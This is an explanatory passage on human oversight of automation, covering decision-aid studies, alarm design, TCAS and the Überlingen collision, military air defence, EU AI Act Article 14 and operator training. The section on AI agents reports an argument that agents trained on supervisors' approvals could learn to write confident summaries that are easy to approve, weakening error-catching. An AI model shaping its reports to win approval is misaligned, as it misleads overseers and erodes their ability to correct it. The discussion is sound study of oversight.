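People can also learn beforehand what a system takes into account, which takes no time during the task. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 students to steer a ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that was right on 28 of 32 turns. Students had eight seconds to act after it advised a turn. The researchers told them that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation at sea. Students followed 68% of the wrong advice, compared with 85% in an earlier experiment where the aid did not consider the rules.

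That comparison is weak evidence for the explanation. The two experiments had different participants, the aid had changed, and each student saw only four errors. Students also followed correct advice on turns 72% of the time, barely more often than they followed wrong advice.

When people have only seconds to act, telling them about the situation is safer than telling them what to do. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, wrong advice was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail can compare this with how the aircraft is handling, which is not possible with a bare command to change the power setting. The evidence is thin, since each group had only nine pilots.

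### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is a system's estimate of the chance that its advice is right, which in theory helps people decide when to check it. Half of the students in the vehicle experiment saw each recommendation marked "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that the first kind was right about 90% of the time and the second about 60%. The table shows what happened to the wrong advice in every 100 missions.

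| Label on the advice | Wrong recommendations | Share that students rejected | Errors that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 5 | 64% | 1.8 |
| Somewhat confident | 20 | 74% | 5.2 |
| No labels (other group) | 25 | 73% | 6.8 |

Students missed about seven errors with or without the confidence labels. They were quicker to accept advice marked "highly confident" and more suspicious of the rest. But the labels didn't show what the mistake might be, so students also rejected more of the correct advice marked "somewhat confident".

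Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit either from showing a percentage beside the ship aid's advice. Of another 56 students, the half who saw it followed 61% of the wrong advice, against 51% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the percentages gave little indication of how much the risk varied. They ran only from 65% to 80%, although the aid was wrong on about 41% of the hardest problems and none of the easiest.

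Experienced pilots benefited from seeing updates on a decision aid's confidence. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls from icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

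The pilots could watch the effect of their actions and change course, whereas the students made one choice per mission. That may explain why confidence information helped the pilots but not the students, although the tasks and participants also differed. However, Tatasciore and colleagues report that many of the pilots simply made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

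Such a rule is at least quick, which matters when there is no time to weigh probabilities. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, 2025) gave people two seconds to classify a shape with help from an aid. The aid's reliability affected performance less when aids of different reliability appeared in random order than when each had its own session. People short of time may therefore struggle to adjust to reliability that changes from one piece of advice to the next. A confidence figure also doesn't protect people when the system is wrong but reports high confidence.

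### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm adds at least one level in between, for example amber for a possible danger and red for a probable one. This should let people save their full attention for red alarms without ignoring amber ones.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared the two kinds of alert with student pilots, who tracked a moving target while watching for nearby aircraft. Graded alerts brought no overall benefit. In the first experiment, they led to quicker responses when the tracking task was easy and slower ones when it was hard. In each run of about 14 minutes, only 10 of the 21 events that triggered the middle (amber) level were real conflicts. Pilots therefore had to look at the display to find out whether an amber alert was real, which takes longer to fit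 in when flying is already difficult.

A group at the Technical University of Berlin has reported better results. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, describe earlier work in which three-level alarms reduced the problems of on-off alarms. A later experiment, *Do we really need more stages?*, compared a four-level alarm with two on-off alarms, one that sounded readily and one that sounded only on strong evidence. The four-level alarm and the stricter on-off alarm both helped people tell real events from false ones. People missed the fewest events with the stricter alarm, probably because they believed it when it sounded, even though the alarm itself missed more events than the other on-off alarm.

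Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, found that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved the student pilots' accuracy as well as their tracking. So no single alarm threshold suits every task. A sensitive alarm makes more sense when people can check it at a glance, as the pilots could on their traffic display. Drivers usually can't, and in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored speech or sound cues about road hazards once these included false alarms, whether or not the cues were otherwise reliable.

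Drivers also need early warnings, but earlier warnings are more often false. According to *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a danger may disappear after an early alert, and drivers then comply less with the next one. A graded alarm could help by starting quietly and becoming urgent only as the danger becomes more certain. That would work for a threat that develops over half a minute, but not for a car that leaves its lane half a second after the first alert.

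### Answering first or having to wait

A cognitive forcing function interrupts people before they quickly accept a system's advice, for example by making them give their own answer first. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause before confirming a diagnosis, or have to name an alternative. Many airlines teach a decision method called FOR-DEC, in which the dash stands for a pause between weighing the options and deciding.

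Forcing designs work better than explanations, at least in single decisions, according to the evidence that *AI Watchdog* reviews. But they don't always work. Three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed mostly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are arguably the ones such designs most need to reach. In the research that *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones that people found frustrating or cumbersome. Operators with a quota or a queue of calls will look for ways around them.

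Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice seems more useful than a timed wait. People who have already inspected the evidence can compare the advice with their own judgment. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, time pressure did not lower the performance of people who saw the advice after their own inspection. A wait gives people nothing to compare with the advice unless they use it to think. Merely asking people to check is weaker still. Skitka's students made as many errors when each instruction included the word "Verify" as when it did not.

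All these designs take time, and people get no help from the system during the forced step. In a 25-second emergency, a five-second pause takes a fifth of the time. A wrong first answer may also make people resist a correct recommendation. For emergencies this short, people need to settle on a plan before the emergency starts, so that they can compare it with the advice when it comes.

### Withholding advice

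A system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers might limit it to the conditions in which they tested it, such as certain weather or aircraft weights, and have it display "no advice" outside them. This removes the errors that people would find hardest to catch, if the software can detect when it is outside those limits.

The vehicle experiment gives an idea of how such a limit might affect accuracy. Students chose the right vehicle on about 82% of missions when they had "somewhat confident" advice, which was right only 60% of the time. The same group was also right on 82% of its practice missions, which came without advice. The advice therefore seems to have added nothing to accuracy, though it cut the average decision time from about 14 seconds to 12. The comparison is rough because students might have improved with practice, but it suggests that designers could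 withhold the least reliable half of the advice with little loss of accuracy, as long as people had two more seconds per decision.

People react differently when an AI sometimes withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it on some decisions at random. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did get, while the others tended to accept less. According to the researchers, experts have to put effort into reconciling each recommendation with their own view, so getting fewer is a relief, while less confident people lose help they wanted.

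The experiment can't show whether withholding advice helps people catch errors, because all the advice was sound. If the adviser were sometimes wrong, greater acceptance among experts could mean more over-reliance. Pilots and controllers presumably consider themselves experts, so designers should test for this.

In safety-critical work, people can also mistake a system's silence for reassurance, so the display has to distinguish "no danger found" from "not checking". And when a system withdraws its advice seconds before a decision, the person has little time to take over, like a driver who gets a late take-over request.

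### Redesigning a diversion recommendation

In the diversion study by Zhang and colleagues, Hamburg closed about an hour before landing, and most pilots who got only recommendations accepted Hanover without considering the traffic. They knew that the software ignored anything missing from its table, so a general disclaimer was not enough. The redesign below aims to make this particular gap visible. Nobody has tested it, though parts of it come from the pilots.

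| Moment | Recommendation version in the study | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | No display | A table of nearby airports, with red only for limits that the aircraft would break |
| Hamburg closes | A ranked list with Hanover first | The same table, unranked, with a "Traffic" column that reads "not checked" |
| Pilot compares airports | The recommendation is already on screen | The pilot marks a first choice |
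| Software gives its view | Nothing further | The ranking appears, and Hanover's row still reads "Traffic: not checked" |
| Before the decision | Nothing further | The pilot asks air traffic control and fills in the column |

The empty column is the most important change because it lets the pilot see that a fact is missing instead of having to remember it. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the software took into account, for example whether its fuel figure included the final reserve, and one suggested a column that pilots could fill in themselves. Designers can't list everything a system leaves out, but they can ask experienced users what they would check. Four pilots who helped plan the study brought up Hanover's traffic unprompted.

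Having the pilot choose an airport before seeing the ranking, as the pilots also suggested, gives the pilot something to compare it with. Using red only for broken limits addresses the bias the study found when a slightly wet runway in Berlin appeared in red. The software should also keep its original ranking on screen if the pilot changes the criteria, because some pilots in the study relaxed criteria until their favourite airport came top and then took that as confirmation.

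Marking a choice might take ten seconds and a radio call a minute or two, and a crew an hour from landing has time for both. If a passenger has a heart attack, the software should skip the marking step and show the nearest suitable airports at once. The table shown in normal flight then has to replace that step by encouraging pilots to settle on a plan before anything goes wrong, as several did in the study. The traffic column would still show "not checked", and the pilot could fill it in after turning towards the airport.

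A joint test of the redesign would need at least three versions of the closure, in which Hanover has room, is busy but usable, or is full. Without the first, a display that only discouraged pilots from choosing Hanover would look like a success. If the redesign cut the share of pilots who wrongly chose Hanover from 75% to 40%, researchers would need about 31 pilots per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, nearly four times as many as in the original study.

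## Deciding who has the final say and how much time they need

A better display can help people catch more of a machine's errors. Whether they should be able to overrule the machine also depends on how often they would overrule it when it is right and whether they can finish checking in time.

### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. A person catches a share c of its errors (the catch rate) and overturns a share f of its correct outputs (the false override rate). The error rate of person and machine together is:

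joint error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − c) is the rate of machine errors that get through, and (1 − e)f is the rate of errors that the person adds. The machine alone would have an error rate of e, so the person helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases and the person reviewing it overturns 0.5% of its correct outputs. Without the person, the system makes 20 errors per thousand decisions. If the person is calm and catches 60% of them, eight get through and the person adds about five, for a total of about 13. If stress cuts the catch rate to 30%, 14 get through and the total rises to about 19, only about one fewer than the system makes alone. Below a catch rate of 24.5%, the person adds more errors than they catch.

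This example assumes that stress changes only the catch rate. If stress makes people more obedient, they should also overturn fewer correct outputs. With a false override rate of 0.2%, the total errors under stress would be about 16 instead of 19. If stress makes people suspicious, they might catch 70% of the errors but overturn 2% of the correct outputs, for a total of about 26 errors, more than the machine alone would make.

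As machines improve, it gets harder for a person to improve on their results. A system that is wrong in only 0.2% of cases makes two errors per thousand on its own, and adding the same calm person raises the total to about six. To reduce the total, they would have to overturn fewer than one in about 830 correct outputs. Loft's air traffic experiment suggests that they would probably also catch a smaller share of the system's errors.

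The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. If a missed machine error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, even the stressed person in the example is worth having, because they stop six serious errors per thousand and add about five minor ones. Where overruling the machine is the more dangerous mistake, the same person does more harm than good.

It is also easy to overestimate the catch rate by testing only errors that the person can see. Fog that obscures a car's camera view also obscures the driver's, and the pilots who diverted to Hanover didn't have the traffic information that the software lacked. If half of a system's errors occur where the person can't see the problem either, a catch rate of 60% on the rest is only 30% overall. That loss is as large as the one from stress in the example.

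### Four ways to divide authority

Designers can require a person to approve each action, let the person veto an action within a time limit, have the machine issue commands that the person must obey, or let the machine act alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "in the loop" only for a person who approves each decision, and "on the loop" for one who monitors and steps in when something looks wrong. A person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results, which is too slow to stop an error in an emergency.

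If the person does nothing, a machine that needs approval waits, while a machine subject to a veto goes ahead. The table applies this to the same invented system and calm person, but on the assumption that the person decides in time in only 80% of cases. Another assumption is that people fail to carry out 5% of commands, whether the commands are right or wrong.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Wrong actions carried out, per thousand decisions | Right actions not carried out, per thousand decisions |
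|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves each action | No action | 6 | 200 |
| Person may veto within a time limit | Machine acts | 10 | 4 |
| Machine commands, person must obey | No action | 19 | 49 |
| Machine acts alone | Machine acts | 20 | 0 |

Requiring approval lets through the fewest wrong actions, but it blocks a fifth of the right ones because the person runs out of time. On these figures, requiring approval is better than giving the person a veto only if a wrong action does about 50 times as much harm as missing a right one. That may be true of firing a missile at an aircraft that might be friendly, but it is hardly true of braking to avoid a collision.

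Having a machine issue commands for a person to carry out seems like a poor choice, since people add errors by disobeying and catch almost none of the machine's. Commands still make sense when the machine decides better than the person in the time available, but cannot carry out the action itself or regulators do not yet trust it to.

### Collision commands and Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which issues commands of this kind. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet it alerts the crew to traffic 48 seconds before that point and commands a climb or descent at 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The designers assumed that pilots would react at once, without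 asking the controller, and would be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. That rate is 25 feet a second, so a crew that spends ten seconds checking loses 250 feet of separation.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter carrying two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was also moving between two screens to handle a late arrival, and maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone line.

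The controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but was told that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction and then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was coming from the left. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

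The 757 crew obeyed promptly but still took longer than the designers had assumed. The German accident investigation bureau BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) records that the captain, alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the command. The aircraft reached a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute 12 seconds after that.

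If the 757 crew had ignored their TCAS command and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below. If the Tupolev crew had obeyed their TCAS command, the aircraft would also have moved apart. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the 757 crew followed TCAS.

Investigators found that both crews had acted as their training required. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The BFU concluded that a TCAS command must have the highest priority, because the system issues one only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed. The Tupolev crew under-relied on a system that was right when they rejected its command, but they had reasons unrelated to stress.

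A rule of this kind has to cover everyone. If each of two crews independently disobeyed 5% of commands, at least one would do so in nearly 10% of encounters. Pilots sometimes fail to act on urgent commands. The International Air Transport Association found that pilots had not responded adequately to a terrain warning in 47% of the 51 accidents and incidents it examined. The rate on all flights with such warnings is probably much lower, because the sample included only accidents and incidents.

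### When the machine acts alone

Some US fighter aircraft, including the F-35, have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map and warns the pilot of an imminent crash. If the pilot does not respond, the system takes control, flies the aircraft clear, and hands control back. A warning alone would not save a pilot who has lost consciousness. A false activation usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing, which is far less serious than hitting the ground.

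MCAS on the 737 MAX also acted alone, but when it acted wrongly it pushed the nose towards the ground, and it could do so repeatedly. An automatic system with the final say needs to be safe even when it acts by mistake.

Aircraft makers have also disagreed about whether software should be able to refuse a pilot's command. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Airbus aircraft, whose "hard" limits stop a pilot from making certain dangerous manoeuvres, with Boeing aircraft, whose "soft" limits warn the pilot but give way if the pilot insists. A hard limit catches a panicked pilot's mistake, while a soft limit lets the pilot go beyond the normal range if that is the only way to avoid a mountain. Both makers have good safety records, and the comparison gives no reason to think either approach is safer overall.

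Hard limits depend on sensors, though. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the aircraft lost its protection against stalling. The crew then stalled it, and the many alerts made the problem very hard to recognise. Pilots who have always had such protection get little practice flying without it, and they are most likely to lose it when the instruments are unreliable.

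Stopping a Level 3 car when the driver ignores a take-over request is a sensible default if the driver is asleep or ill, but stopping in a live lane is dangerous. In the San Antonio crash, the Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway when the Ford hit it. A better fallback would move the car to the hard shoulder first, but the automation would have to keep working for longer after reaching its limits.

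### Military errors in both directions

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with similar settings. In one mode, the system identifies a threat and a person decides whether to fire. In another, it fires by itself unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues describe how the Army and the Navy used these systems differently, and how both services made fatal mistakes.

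During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because operators have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's operating philosophy, displays and software. Other critics blamed training that relied on rote drills. In some of the incidents the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed firing on a misidentified target. The operator had the authority to refuse but had learned to react quickly and trust the system, so this human check provided very little protection.

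The Navy gave the sailors who used its Aegis system more responsibility for identifying aircraft, and trained them to expect some of the equipment to fail. In 1988, the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, disregarded the system's correct identification of Iran Air flight 655. They reported that the airliner was descending when Aegis showed it climbing, and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had been warned of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, the year before.

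Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the system's evidence, which suggests that they saw what they expected to see. It's not clear, then, that they weighed the evidence and rejected it. Either way, their authority to overrule the system let their error through.

Together, the two cases suggest that training and default settings matter as much as who formally has the final say. They don't show which service had the better policy, because nobody has published how often Patriot and Aegis crews correctly stopped or overruled their systems, and the joint error rate can't be worked out without those figures.

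### What a real check requires

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for an effective human check: the person must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. The list was written about hospitals, but it fits these accidents well. The 737 MAX crews did not know about MCAS before the first crash, and the Zurich controller had too little time. The Tupolev's copilot read the TCAS command correctly, but he had no assigned duties on that flight and could only point it out.

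Being able to intervene means that a person's decision takes effect. In an example from *Human-controllable AI* (2025), when a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change it and must then use the changed version. For military systems, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that designers make model output easy to reject and trace, escalate doubtful cases, and prevent any output from triggering force directly. These are sensible aims when a target is chosen hours ahead. But when a missile will arrive in seconds, a ban on automatic firing means that an operator must approve the response, and some missiles will get through while the operator decides.

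Time is the easiest of the four conditions to get wrong. Designers should measure how long people need to reject wrong advice while all the related alarms are sounding. Boeing did not do this for the 737 MAX.

Designers should plan for slow operators as well as typical ones. Suppose operators would reject 60% of wrong actions given unlimited time, but one in five operators needs more than ten seconds to decide. A ten-second veto window would then catch 48% of wrong actions. If only one in five could decide within ten seconds, it would catch 12%, and the designer would do better to find more time or choose an automatic response that is safe even when it is wrong.

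### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including software that ranks emergency calls. The current text of *Article 14*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them "in a safe state", though a ship or an aircraft may have no such state.

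Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of the bias but does not regulate the bias itself. Awareness seems to help only partly, since explaining over-reliance to the students in Skitka's study reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

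Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the provider, although some of the causes lie with the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, but it also decides how busy they are. Enforcement would also be hard, because a regulator would have to show that someone relied too much on a system when nobody may know the right answer. Article 14 covers three of the four conditions in the Duke commentary (knowledge, authority and the means to intervene) but does not mention the fourth, time. A regulator could perhaps interpret the general requirement for effective oversight to include it.

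For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation is important because Skitka's pairs of students, who worked side by side, did no better than students working alone.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, such as those for emergency calls, must now comply from 2 December 2027. The previous date was 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes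 significantly.

Article 14 largely does not cover cars and civil aircraft, even after 2028. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles of the amended Act apply to products under certain transport laws, and Article 14 is not one of them. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules for AI safety components. The rules that matter for pilots and drivers will therefore come from aviation and vehicle regulators.

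### Oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, often using other programs, and asks a person to approve some of the steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. People approve so many requests that they stop reading them. They also lose their skills and their understanding of what is going on, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

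Mitchell and colleagues raise a problem that older automation did not have. Developers may train agents on people's approvals, and a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, and supervisors would catch even fewer errors, although nobody intended this.

The argument is plausible, but the paper is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of its evidence on agents comes from software developers' accounts of their own work, and it cites no study that measured how often the same supervisors caught errors before and after months of working with an agent. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. This difference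 is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Some of their proposals would save the person's attention for decisions that need it. An agent could act without approval within fixed limits and group related actions for review. An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's output to measure how many the supervisor catches during real work. Planted errors might be acceptable in a dispatch centre if software removed them before they reached an ambulance crew, but not in an aircraft in flight.

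### Keeping human authority at a cost

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that, on average, people make less accurate decisions than statistical models on the kinds of cases the models learned from. There are still practical reasons to keep a person in charge. The person may know something the model doesn't, as the pilots who asked about Hanover's traffic did. The average is also weak evidence about situations unlike those in the training data. A fault in one piece of software can affect every vehicle that uses it on the same day, while people tend to make different mistakes.

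Other arguments for human authority don't depend on accuracy. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that respect for human dignity requires people to have the final say or a right of review in areas such as health care, employment and criminal justice, and that those affected must be able to get an explanation and challenge the result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses on the person affected by the decision. A judge who signs off on an AI recommendation keeps formal authority, but the defendant may still have no way to question the recommendation.

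These arguments are strongest for decisions that take days and that people can appeal. They are much weaker in the last 35 seconds before a mid-air collision, when neither an explanation nor a pilot's right to ignore a correct command helps the passengers. People can exercise their authority earlier, by deciding which systems to certify, when to switch them on and which instruction has priority in an emergency. For example, people made the rule that pilots must obey TCAS, and they can change it.

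Giving someone the final say without enough time to use it can also be unfair to them. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when the whole system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The column adds that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having none. An operator who believes that someone else can stop an error may not look for errors, and a designer who counts on a human veto may leave out an automatic safeguard.

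If a society still wants a person to decide, it can at least estimate how many more errors will result. Letting the calm person from the earlier example have the final say adds about four errors per thousand to the machine's two. A legislature might accept that for prison sentences, where a defendant can appeal, but not for collision avoidance.

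## Training operators to notice and reject wrong advice

The authority to overrule a machine is useful only to an operator who can tell when the machine is wrong. Organisations usually try to teach this by describing the system's limits. At a business aviation safety event in October 2026, for example, the pilot Alex Fiorini said that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*. In experiments, however, people who hear such advice often go on behaving as before.

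### Why warnings change so little

On the Volvo track, more than a quarter of drivers hit the object even though researchers had told them all to supervise the car. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even in experts. In a simulated baggage search with 120 people, explaining why the aid made mistakes slowed them down without improving their detection of prohibited items.

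Telling operators about an aid sometimes changes how they use it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants searched for underwater mines with an automated aid. Those who knew how often it gave false alarms trusted it more than the others did, and they were about equally ready to report a mine whether the aid gave few false alarms or many. The others' readiness changed with the aid's false alarm rate. Information can also do harm, as when West Point cadets accepted more wrong advice after hearing that the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

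A rule such as "cross-check the computer" is easy to apply in a classroom, where the instructor has just brought it up. At work, people have to recognise when to apply it, and a wrong recommendation usually looks just like a right one. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports a simulator study that separates knowing a response from recognising when to use it. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that matched the ones they had practised, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors because they had trouble recognising which emergency they were in.

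Noticing that something is wrong may not be enough either. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator with an altimeter that lagged behind the true height. All 16 remarked on the problem, but 12 still followed the faulty instrument, ignoring the computed guidance on their display, until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Five pilots made no visible attempt to check a correct altimeter elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five went off altitude.

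### Letting trainees see the system fail

One alternative to a warning is to let trainees experience a failure before they rely on the system. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half of the students also saw it miss two of ten faults during training and got feedback on whether they had noticed.

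In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups missed it at similar rates, 22% and 18%. The first group had learned much the same lesson from a single failure during the test. With failure training, people are therefore still surprised by a first failure, but it happens where nobody gets hurt.

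The students learned that the alarm could stay silent, but they went on trusting the aid's diagnoses. When the aid named the wrong cause for the last fault, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

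Another experiment suggests that this narrowness persists for at least a week. Each of its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that always worked, one that misdiagnosed faults, or one that missed them. A week later, they faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Training therefore has to include each kind of error that matters, including wrong commands and missed alarms.

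The benefit is clearer when the training error and the later error are of the same kind. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar task, again with a warning to cross-check. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed this last diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). Among the groups that worked longest with the aid, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others, and took no longer to decide.

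Both experiments trained students in a calm laboratory and tested them within a few hours of the training. They are good evidence that people learn more from a failure in training than from a warning, but weak evidence about whether pilots would still apply the lesson a year later.

Some people who did check also made errors. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach's experiment, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seemed to have looked at the numbers with little or no awareness of what they showed. An instructor could ask trainees to say what a reading should be before they look at it, so that a mismatch stands out. This seems sensible but is untested here.

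### Rehearsing under stress

People who can catch an error when calm may fail to do so when frightened. In stress rehearsal, trainees usually first learn how stress affects them and how to cope with it, for example by controlling their breathing. They then practise the task while the instructor raises the pressure in steps.

*Stress training enhances novice pilot performance in a stressful operational flight* (2011) tested stress training on 30 people who had never flown. Christopher McClernon and colleagues randomly assigned them to ordinary simulator training or to training that added coping techniques and a cold-water stressor. Trainees in the stress group learned with a foot in cold water, according to *Training Notes and News*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA. Everyone then flew the same manoeuvres in a real light aircraft. The stress-trained group made significantly fewer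 errors and said they felt more relaxed. A pooled analysis of pressure training, mostly in sport and policing, also found a benefit of about two-thirds of a standard deviation for both novices and experienced people.

McClernon's experiment is unusual because it tested people in a real aircraft, but it measured how well they flew, not whether they caught a machine's mistakes. The training also combined cold water with coping techniques, so either could explain the result. McClernon was unsure how and when instructors should introduce stress. Waiting until trainees can do the task calmly is reasonable, since someone still learning where to look has little attention to spare. Instructors can use this approach whether stress makes people more obedient to machines or more suspicious of them, because they can include both good and bad advice in the rehearsal and see which way each trainee tends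 to err.

### Practice that surprises pilots

In standard simulator checks, pilots can often guess from the pattern of the session what will happen next, according to Inside Science. Skills learned this way may be "brittle", working in the check but failing in an emergency. The researcher Annemarie Landman told PsyPost in 2018 that it was still unclear whether, and how much, training needed to surprise or stress pilots.

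Landman and colleagues compared two ways of teaching 20 airline pilots to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten pilots practised in a predictable order and knew which failure was coming. The other ten practised a mixture of failures, with varying wind and timing, and knew only that something would go wrong. Both groups practised for about 30 minutes. In a surprise test, the right engine lost power after the aircraft began its takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

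That is a large difference even for such small groups, but the test came soon after the practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts.

A second test in the same experiment was less encouraging. The airspeed display slowly began to read too low, a fault that neither group had practised. The pilots with varied practice took about 118 seconds on average to recognise it and the others about 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice had taught them how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, which helped in a new situation of the same type, but there is no sign that it made them better at spotting a misleading instrument. Instructors who want crews to catch wrong advice will have to vary the wrong advice itself, by changing its topic, its timing and the evidence against it.

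### Skills that fade

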